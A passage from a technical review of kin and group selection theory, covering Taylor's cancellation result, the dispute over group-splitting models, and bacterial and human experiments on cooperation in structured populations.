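In Taylor's own version, the actor also receives a share b/N of the benefit. Step 2 then contributes bF instead of bR, and selection favours the act only if b/N exceeds c, so the actor must herself make a net gain. This is the threshold for a shared public good with many demes and lone migrants.

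David Sloan Wilson and two colleagues had already found such a balance in simulations of females breeding on a grid. Taylor's companion paper, *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment*, extends the result to any regular lattice of sites and any pattern of dispersal, if all sites are alike and cannot support extra offspring. Hamilton himself had warned that local competition would slow the spread of altruism.

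The finding about lone migrants who leave in proportion to fitness is the same cancellation in a finite population. The logarithm of the cooperator's chance of taking over divided by the defector's, -w[b + c(MN - 1)], equals w(MN - 1) times

Rb - c with R = -1/(MN - 1),

which is Hamilton's expression for one well-mixed group of MN strangers. Deme-mates are nearly identical by descent, but selection treats them as if they were unrelated. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* describes this in terms of relatedness itself: the 1994 paper shows that Hamilton's rule gives the right condition if relatedness is measured relative to the local competitors instead of the whole population.

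### What breaks the cancellation

Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that cooperation needs a difference between how closely individuals are related to those they help and how closely they are related to those they compete with. Several changes to Taylor's assumptions create such a difference.

- **Room to expand.** If a deme can support the extra offspring, they need not displace relatives. Taylor calls this capacity elasticity and notes that no place can expand indefinitely, so the altruistic type has to keep reaching new places that can. Demes that grow larger when they consist of cooperators are elastic in this sense.
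- **Travelling in groups.** Relatives who leave together remain together without crowding those at home. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists this "budding" among the known exceptions, along with expansion into empty sites and different dispersal rates for the two sexes. Migrating pairs and whole-deme splits are examples of it.
- **Helping before dispersal.** Suppose each female has k offspring, which help one another just before they leave. Taylor finds the same threshold, b/c > N, as for offspring that play the game before migrating under hard selection. With N = 4 and k = 10, the helper's own share of the benefit at that threshold is only a tenth of its cost, so helping is a real sacrifice.

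The dB rule on graphs also separates helping from competing, because individuals help their neighbours but compete with individuals two steps away.

### The dispute over groups that split

Traulsen and Nowak presented their 2006 splitting model as group selection, distinct from kin selection. They doubted that the usual kin selection methods could produce its results. Those methods test for evolutionary stability, which is whether a resident type can resist a rare mutant, and the test does not determine which type prevails in a finite population.

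Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) took up the challenge in *Group selection and kin selection*. They kept every assumption of the splitting model and started from the product rho_C × Phi_C. Under weak selection, a small change in behaviour changes the product by

(1/M) × change in rho_C + (1/N) × change in Phi_C.

They found that selection within a group depends only on how an individual's behaviour affects its own fitness, and helping lowers that fitness. Selection between groups also depends on the behaviour of group-mates, weighted by relatedness. This relatedness is 1 because splitting and migration are so rare that each group descends from a single ancestor by the time either happens.

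Without migration, the sum is positive if

(M - 1)(b - c) > (N - 1)[c + b/(N - 1)].

Each side of the condition is a number of steps multiplied by Rb - c, with a minus sign on the right. The left side has M - 1 group replacements, in which R is 1, and the right side has N - 1 steps inside the first group, in which R is -1/(N - 1). The condition rearranges to b/c > 1 + N/(M - 2), the threshold for splitting. Lehmann and colleagues also recovered Traulsen and Nowak's exact condition with migration.

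They then analysed a more typical kin selection model, in which all adults die each generation and every group produces daughter groups in proportion to its average fecundity. The daughter groups compete across the whole population, and a fraction m of individuals then migrate. With many groups and low migration, helping spreads if

b/c > 1 + N/M + 2Nm.

This rule has the same form as the rule for splitting, with 2Nm in place of z, the number of migrants per split. When M is very large, it is Hamilton's rule with R = 1/(1 + 2Nm). It needs no correction for local competition because whole groups compete with groups from anywhere, so extra offspring do not crowd out their relatives at home.

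Lehmann and colleagues concluded that the splitting model works by kin selection, because limited dispersal means that individuals help others with whom they share a recent ancestor. They thought that calling it a different mechanism only creates confusion.

### Replies and remaining disagreements

In a 2010 reply, *Mathematics of kin and group selection*, Traulsen argued that a fixation probability takes into account every frequency of cooperators on the way to takeover, while inclusive fitness theory gives the direction of selection at one frequency. This difference matters in coordination games, where the direction changes with frequency. It has little effect on the donation game under weak selection, where the defectors' payoff advantage is constant. Lehmann and colleagues had in any case worked with the fixation probability itself.

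Nowak also defended the separation. He and his colleagues reserve the term kin selection for behaviour that depends on recognising relatives, and they distinguish group selection, which has two levels of competition, from "spatial selection", in which cooperators only form clusters. They regard assortment, the tendency of cooperators to meet cooperators, as a result of such mechanisms and not a mechanism itself. This part of the dispute is about wording. Under their definition, none of the deme models involves kin selection, because cooperators help everyone in their deme, whereas Lehmann and colleagues' definition covers any model with limited dispersal and local help.

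Nowak and colleagues also object that relatedness has become a quantity that theorists can adjust to fit each case. R did take different values in the calculations above: 1 between groups, -1/(N - 1) inside a group and -1/(MN - 1) for lone migrants. Each value follows from the definition once we know who competes with whom, so it is not arbitrary, but a family tree alone is not enough to calculate it.

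*The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010) widened the debate by arguing that standard natural selection theory, with precise models of population structure, is simpler than inclusive fitness theory and superior to it. Birch and Okasha (2015) recount that a rebuttal appeared in *Nature* the following March. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (2016), a review, reports that most biologists consider kin and multilevel selection formally equivalent, although the number of dissenters has grown. Some researchers on the group selection side also consider them equivalent. The University of Vermont reported that Wade, Goodnight and their co-authors translated the equations of a strongly kin-selectionist group into classic group selection equations and found them the same.

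The equivalence rests on a rearrangement that *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* applies to a different problem:

Rb - c = (b - c)R - c(1 - R).

In large groups, the first term on the right is selection between groups and the second is selection within them. If R is 1, groups are uniform and only the first term remains. Under soft selection, only the second remains, as in Taylor's model. Lion, Jansen and Day argue in *Evolution in structured populations* that the debate often confuses the biological process with the mathematics used to describe it.

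A more substantial disagreement concerns games in which the effect of helping depends on how many others help. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, accepts that Hamilton's rule always gives the right direction of selection in linear group selection models, where each contribution has the same effect. But he argues that if a contribution matters only when enough others contribute, no meaningful definition of b and c makes the rule always work. One can find values that fit only by working backwards from the outcome. He also distinguishes the rule from the process, since selection between groups need not involve kin, for instance if people with the same norms seek each other out without having learned them from a common source.

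A repeated public goods game illustrates the problem with nonlinear effects. In Schonmann and colleagues' model, cooperators contribute in the first round and continue only if at least a fraction c/b of the group contributed in the previous round. Groups compete globally, as in Lehmann and colleagues' second model. For b/c = 3, the table gives the relatedness that rare cooperators need in order to spread, calculated from the paper's equation for large groups and weak selection.

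| Average number of rounds | Relatedness needed | Migrants per group per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 6.4 |

With one round, the requirement is Hamilton's rule, R > c/b. With more rounds, the requirement depends on the whole distribution of relatives across groups, not just average relatedness, because cooperation continues round after round in groups that happen to contain many close relatives. Schonmann and colleagues find that one widely used kin selection method gives wrong answers in some such cases. They call their more general condition an extension of Hamilton's rule and recommend combining the group and kin selection perspectives.

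### Cancellation between groups

The splitting model avoids competition among relatives because a new group can replace any other group, but real groups may compete mainly with their neighbours. Akdeniz and van Veelen studied M groups of N individuals arranged in a ring. At each step, an individual reproduces within its group, a whole group copies itself, or two individuals from neighbouring groups trade places. Cooperation has a cost c, which lowers the individual's chance of reproducing within its group, and a benefit b, which raises the group's chance of being copied.

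They compared two rules for the copied group. Under global competition, the copy replaces a random group, and the groups in between move over by one place to make room. Under local competition, it nearly always replaces a neighbour of its parent. Let R_0 be the relatedness within a group, R_1 the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups, and A the number of individual reproduction events per group reproduction event. Under weak selection, cooperators win if

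global: b/c > (A/N) × (1 - R_0)/R_0

local: b/c > (A/N) × (1 - R_0)/[(1 - 1/M)(R_0 - R_1)].

Under local competition, R_1 is subtracted because a cooperative group tends to have cooperative neighbours, which are harder to outcompete and whose members are relatives. This is Taylor's cancellation with groups in place of individuals. Local competition also tends to raise R_0, which helps cooperators, but Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that the local threshold is still higher whenever there are more than three groups. The gap was similar in simulations with w = 0.1.

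As migration becomes very rare, nearly all groups become uniform, and their arrangement affects how quickly one type takes over but not its chance of doing so, as on any circulation graph. The gap therefore disappears, and the threshold of 1 + N/(M - 2) for splitting should also hold for groups in a ring. Lehmann and colleagues point out that their rule for groups that exchange migrants every generation depends on global competition, so it is too optimistic if neighbours compete.

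Field estimates have the same weakness. Researchers often measure F_ST, which describes how much groups differ genetically and corresponds to R_0, and conclude that cooperation can spread if the benefit to the group divided by the cost to the individual exceeds

(1 - F_ST)/F_ST.

For F_ST = 0.1, the threshold is 9. If groups compete only with their neighbours, the denominator becomes R_0 - R_1, and a relatedness of 0.05 between neighbouring groups then gives a threshold of 18. Akdeniz and van Veelen consider local competition the more realistic assumption for human groups. Their examples include warfare among the Enga of Papua New Guinea and feuds between adjacent Shilluk settlements along the Nile.

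## What do experiments show?

Experiments with bacteria support several parts of the theory. Cooperators spread when groups start from very few cells and the whole population mixes again after each round of growth, but low migration alone does not help them. Experiments on networks of demes have so far tracked antibiotic-resistant mutants instead of cooperators. Experiments with people on fixed networks have produced conflicting results, partly because their payoffs differed. No experiment appears to have measured a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population when migration is rare enough for the product rho_C × Phi_C to apply.

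### Pooling the groups after each round

In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) engineered two strains of *E. coli*. Producers release a signalling molecule that switches on resistance to an antibiotic in any cell it enters. Non-producers respond to the molecule but do not make it. In every mixed culture the non-producers grew faster, but cultures with more producers grew larger.

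The experimenters prepared ten cultures containing 10 to 95 percent producers, grew them with the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours and pooled equal volumes of all ten. The producers' share did not rise in any single culture, but their share of the pool rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points over 19 trials.

They then created differences between groups by chance, diluting a mixture with 10 percent producers so strongly that each of 288 wells received only a few cells. The cells grew, spent 12 hours in medium with the antibiotic, and went into a common pool that seeded the next round. Over several rounds, the producers' share rose from 10 percent to more than 95 percent.

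The cultures have to merge before growth slows, as in the model of Melbinger and colleagues, because at maximum density a culture with 20 percent producers is about as large as one with 80 percent.

*Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to a form of help that harms the helper much more. Its *E. coli* cooperators burst when they meet an antibiotic and release an enzyme that breaks it down, which lets the few surviving cooperators grow again. Cheaters make no enzyme, so the antibiotic keeps suppressing them in wells without cooperators, but in mixed wells they recover first and take over. Almost all of the cooperators' descendants therefore come from wells without cheaters.

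Let n be the average number of cells that found a well and x the cooperators' share of the founders. If cells enter wells at random, and wells of pure cooperators grow as large as mixed wells, the condition that Wen and colleagues derive simplifies to

n < ln(1/x)/(1 - x).

| Cooperators' share of founders | Cooperators gain if the average number of founders is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
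| 90% | 1.05 |

For each treatment, a robotic system filled two 384-well plates. Cultures that start from one or two cells grow at very different rates, so the system diluted each one to a common density before adding the antibiotic. When cooperators and cheaters started in equal shares, cooperators gained if wells had fewer than about 1.5 founders on average and lost if they had more. This threshold was close to the predicted 1.4. With two founders per well, cooperators could still gain if the dose was high enough, because the enzyme in mixed wells then removed too little of the antibiotic for the cheaters to recover fully.

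Both experiments tested whether differences between groups can outweigh a loss within every mixed group. The experimenters pooled all the wells at the end of each round, which is very unlike rare migration.

### Relatedness against local competition

Taylor's cancellation is hard to test in nature because lower dispersal raises both relatedness and local competition. Experimenters can vary the two separately in the laboratory.

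One experiment used the siderophore producer *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and a mutant that does not make its main siderophore. Each population had 12 tubes, and each tube started with a million cells. Tubes founded by a single clone gave high relatedness, and tubes founded by two clones gave low relatedness. Under global competition, which is close to hard selection, the experimenters mixed all the cultures before drawing the founders of the next round, so tubes that had grown more contributed more. Under local competition, which is close to soft selection, every tube contributed the same number of colonies.

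Each of the four combinations of high or low relatedness with local or global competition had four populations. All started with equal numbers of the two strains and went through six rounds of 24 hours, or about 42 generations. Producers did better with high relatedness and with global competition. Their share rose significantly in only one combination, stayed about the same in another and fell in the other two. Relatedness also mattered less when competition was local. This fits the theory, because if tubes of a single clone all contribute equally to the next round, the more productive tubes gain no advantage.

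*Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation* (Kümmerli, Gardner and colleagues, 2009) tested the effect of dispersal in the same species. Limited dispersal did not favour siderophore production, but dispersal in groups did. The result supports both Taylor's cancellation and the prediction that migrating in groups can prevent it.

Weakening competition inside the group can also help cooperators. Kümmerli and colleagues (2010) randomised reproductive success, so that a strain could not gain by outgrowing its neighbours, and cooperation was favoured. Hauert and Imhof's condition for cooperators to win with lone migrants rests on the same idea, although their model weakens competition within demes without removing it.

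Dispersal can matter for other reasons too. When *P. aeruginosa* evolved for 1,200 generations in nine environments, selection for more siderophore production was particularly strong where individuals dispersed less, and cheating was insignificant. When cells move little, more of the siderophore may also stay near its producers, an effect not included in the cancellation argument.

The pattern of migration clearly affected which viruses prevailed in an experiment with *E. coli* and a virus that infects it. In *Local migration promotes competitive restraint in a host-pathogen 'tragedy of the commons'*, Kerr, Neuhauser and colleagues (2006) spread bacteria and viruses over a large network of small cultures. "Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones when both shared the same bacteria, but prudent viruses were more productive alone. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was restricted to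 nearby cultures, and rapacious ones evolved when migrants could go anywhere. Local cultures often died out and had to be recolonised, so productive groups had empty places to fill, which they would not have with demes of constant size.

### Resistant mutants on stars

The theory of stars and circulation graphs predicts how links between demes affect a mutant with a constant advantage. Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen (2023), in *Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations*, compared four demes of *P. aeruginosa* linked as a star with four demes that were all linked to one another. They introduced an antibiotic-resistant mutant into one leaf, at one cell per thousand. A low dose of the antibiotic gave the mutant an advantage of about 20 percent. Every day they diluted the cultures and exchanged a fixed share of cells between linked demes.

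| Share of cells exchanged | Where the mutant spread faster |
|---|---|
| 20% or 30% | Fully linked demes |
| 1% or 10% | No clear difference |
| 0.01% or 0.001% | Star, modestly and only for a time |

The experiments also tested unequal migration between demes. At low migration, the mutant spread faster on the star than on fully linked demes when more cells moved towards the centre than away from it. The star had no advantage when the flows were balanced or mostly outward. Marrec and colleagues predict an effect in the same direction for rare migration. Carrying over fewer cells each day made the star's advantage larger and extended it to about 30 generations, which suggests that the star protects rare mutants from chance loss.

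However, the experiment measured how fast the mutant spread, not its chance of fixation. *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs* simulates the same set-up, with ten million cells per deme after each dilution and 10,000 mutants initially in one deme. The mutants outgrow the residents by a factor of about 2.5 every day, so they are almost certain to take over, whatever the pattern of links between demes.

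The simulations also did not reproduce the star's advantage. On the star, migration from the centre to each leaf was as frequent as migration between two fully linked demes, and migration from each leaf to the centre was three times as frequent. A mutant that started in a leaf still spread no faster than on fully linked demes, because it first had to cross the centre. It would spread faster if the rate from each leaf to the centre were more than three times the rate between two fully linked demes. Something the model leaves out may therefore have helped the mutants in the experiment at the lowest migration rates.

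In *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a later experiment, Chakraborty and Kassen (2026) let resistance arise by natural mutation over about 100 generations instead of introducing a mutant. They again compared a star with fully linked demes, now with large and small populations and high and low migration, and ran eight replicates of each combination. In small populations, the star adapted up to 1.5 times as fast as the fully linked demes. In large populations, the arrangement of links made no difference. The migration rate had no detectable effect at either population size.

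The evidence from small populations was clearer for the density the bacteria reached (p < 0.01) than for their growth rate (p = 0.06). Chakraborty and Kassen propose a combination of two effects. Leaves exchange cells only with the centre, so fewer beneficial mutants compete at once, and a rare mutant that reaches a new deme is less likely to disappear by chance. Genome sequences are consistent with this explanation, because the same genes mutated in multiple replicates more often in the small stars than in the other treatments.

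These results do not carry over directly to cooperators in the donation game, because an amplifying star should lower their chance of fixation. None of these network experiments included cooperators, so that prediction remains untested.

### People on fixed networks

Experiments with people have tested a different part of the theory, the rule that cooperation succeeds on a graph of individuals if b/c > k. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, varied the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, and the number of neighbours, k. In each round, players chose whether to pay a cost to benefit their neighbours. Cooperation stayed high when b/c was above k, but declined when b/c was k or lower, or when the experimenters kept shuffling the players' positions.

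In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 625 of their 1,229 participants on a lattice where everyone had four neighbours, and the rest on a network where the number of neighbours varied widely. Cooperation reached the same level on both, similar to the level in populations without any network.

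The payoffs account for part of the difference. In the larger experiment, two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0. Because this is not a donation game, the more general condition σR + S > T + σP applies. With four neighbours, σ is 5/3 under the dB rule, and the two sides are 11.7 and 10, so cooperators should be favoured. Under imitation, the donation-game threshold of k + 2 corresponds to σ = (k + 3)/(k + 1), or 1.4. The two sides are then 9.8 and 10, so defectors should be narrowly favoured. These payoffs were so close to the boundary that the prediction depends on how people change their behaviour. Rand and colleagues' most favourable treatment had b/c = 6 and two neighbours, well above the thresholds of 2 under dB and 4 under imitation.

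Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that players responded to what their neighbours had done in the previous round and ignored their neighbours' earnings. A player was more likely to cooperate after a round in which many neighbours had cooperated, especially if the player had cooperated too. The dB and imitation rules both assume that people tend to copy those who earn more. If people do not, the higher payoffs inside a cluster of cooperators cannot spread cooperation.

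People can sustain cooperation by responding to their neighbours' actions, as tit-for-tat players do. A fixed network lets them meet the same neighbours repeatedly, which shuffling prevents. The agreement with b/c > k in Rand and colleagues' experiment may therefore come partly from reciprocity rather than from the process the rule describes.

### How far the experiments are from rare migration

In the rare-migration regime, far fewer than one migrant should cross each link while a type takes over a deme. The network experiment of Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen came closest to this regime, but at its lowest migration rate about 100 cells still crossed each link every day. In a deme of ten million cells, if the ratio of mutants to residents grows 2.5-fold a day, the mutant needs about 25 days to go from one cell in a thousand to a complete takeover. About 2,500 cells would cross each link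 in that time, whereas the regime requires well under one.

A proper test would need much smaller demes. Hernández-Navarro and colleagues point out that microfluidic devices can hold patches of 10 to 100 cells. They also suggest a row of linked chemostats, vessels that keep a culture growing at a constant volume, with neighbours exchanging between 0.001 and 10 percent of their volume per hour. New beneficial mutations would rarely appear in a population of a few dozen cells, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues had to stop their first experiment after 35 to 40 generations to limit the number of such mutations.

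An experimental test would need strains that stay either cooperators or defectors. In *Cost of cooperation rules selection for cheats in bacterial metapopulations* (Dumas and Kümmerli, 2011), 84.6 percent of the cheats that evolved still made some siderophore, and moderately increasing iron in only some patches changed how strongly selection favoured cheats. Engineered strains like those of Chuang and colleagues, grown in a uniform medium, would avoid both problems. The shared good would also have to stay within its deme, and the experimenters would have to know whether cooperative demes send out more migrants.

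Waiting for rare migrants would take too long. With one migrant per thousand individuals in each generation, a successful neutral mutant in the six-deme example would need 4,170 generations to fix, or nearly 600 days at seven generations a day. But the migration rate cancels from the fixation probability, so experimenters could instead let every deme become uniform, move one cell from a randomly chosen deme to another, and repeat as soon as the contest ended. A successful neutral mutant would then need about 100 moves on average, and most moves would be followed by a short contest or none. Choosing the source deme at random imposes soft selection, while choosing it in proportion to each deme's growth would impose hard selection.

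The main obstacle is the number of replicates needed. Estimating a probability to within about 20 percent takes roughly 25 successful takeovers. The next table shows how many runs this would require in the six-deme example, with b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.1 and equal sending.

| What the experiment measures | Predicted chance | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| One cooperator takes over its own deme (rho_C) | 0.181 | 140 |
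| Cooperators spread from one deme to all six (Phi_C) | 0.023 | 1,100 |
| One cooperator takes over all six demes | 0.0042 | 6,000 |
| One defector takes over all six demes | 0.153 | 160 |

Testing the product means measuring the first three quantities separately and checking whether the third equals the first times the second. With ten cells per deme, a size that microfluidic devices can reach, the cooperator's chance of taking over all six demes would fall to about one in 11,000, which is too small to measure. With weaker selection, at w = 0.02, the chance is 0.0074, less than half the neutral 0.0167, and about 3,400 runs would be enough. Starting with lone defectors would take much less effort and test the same factorisation, but measuring cooperator fixation itself requires runs that start with lone cooperators.
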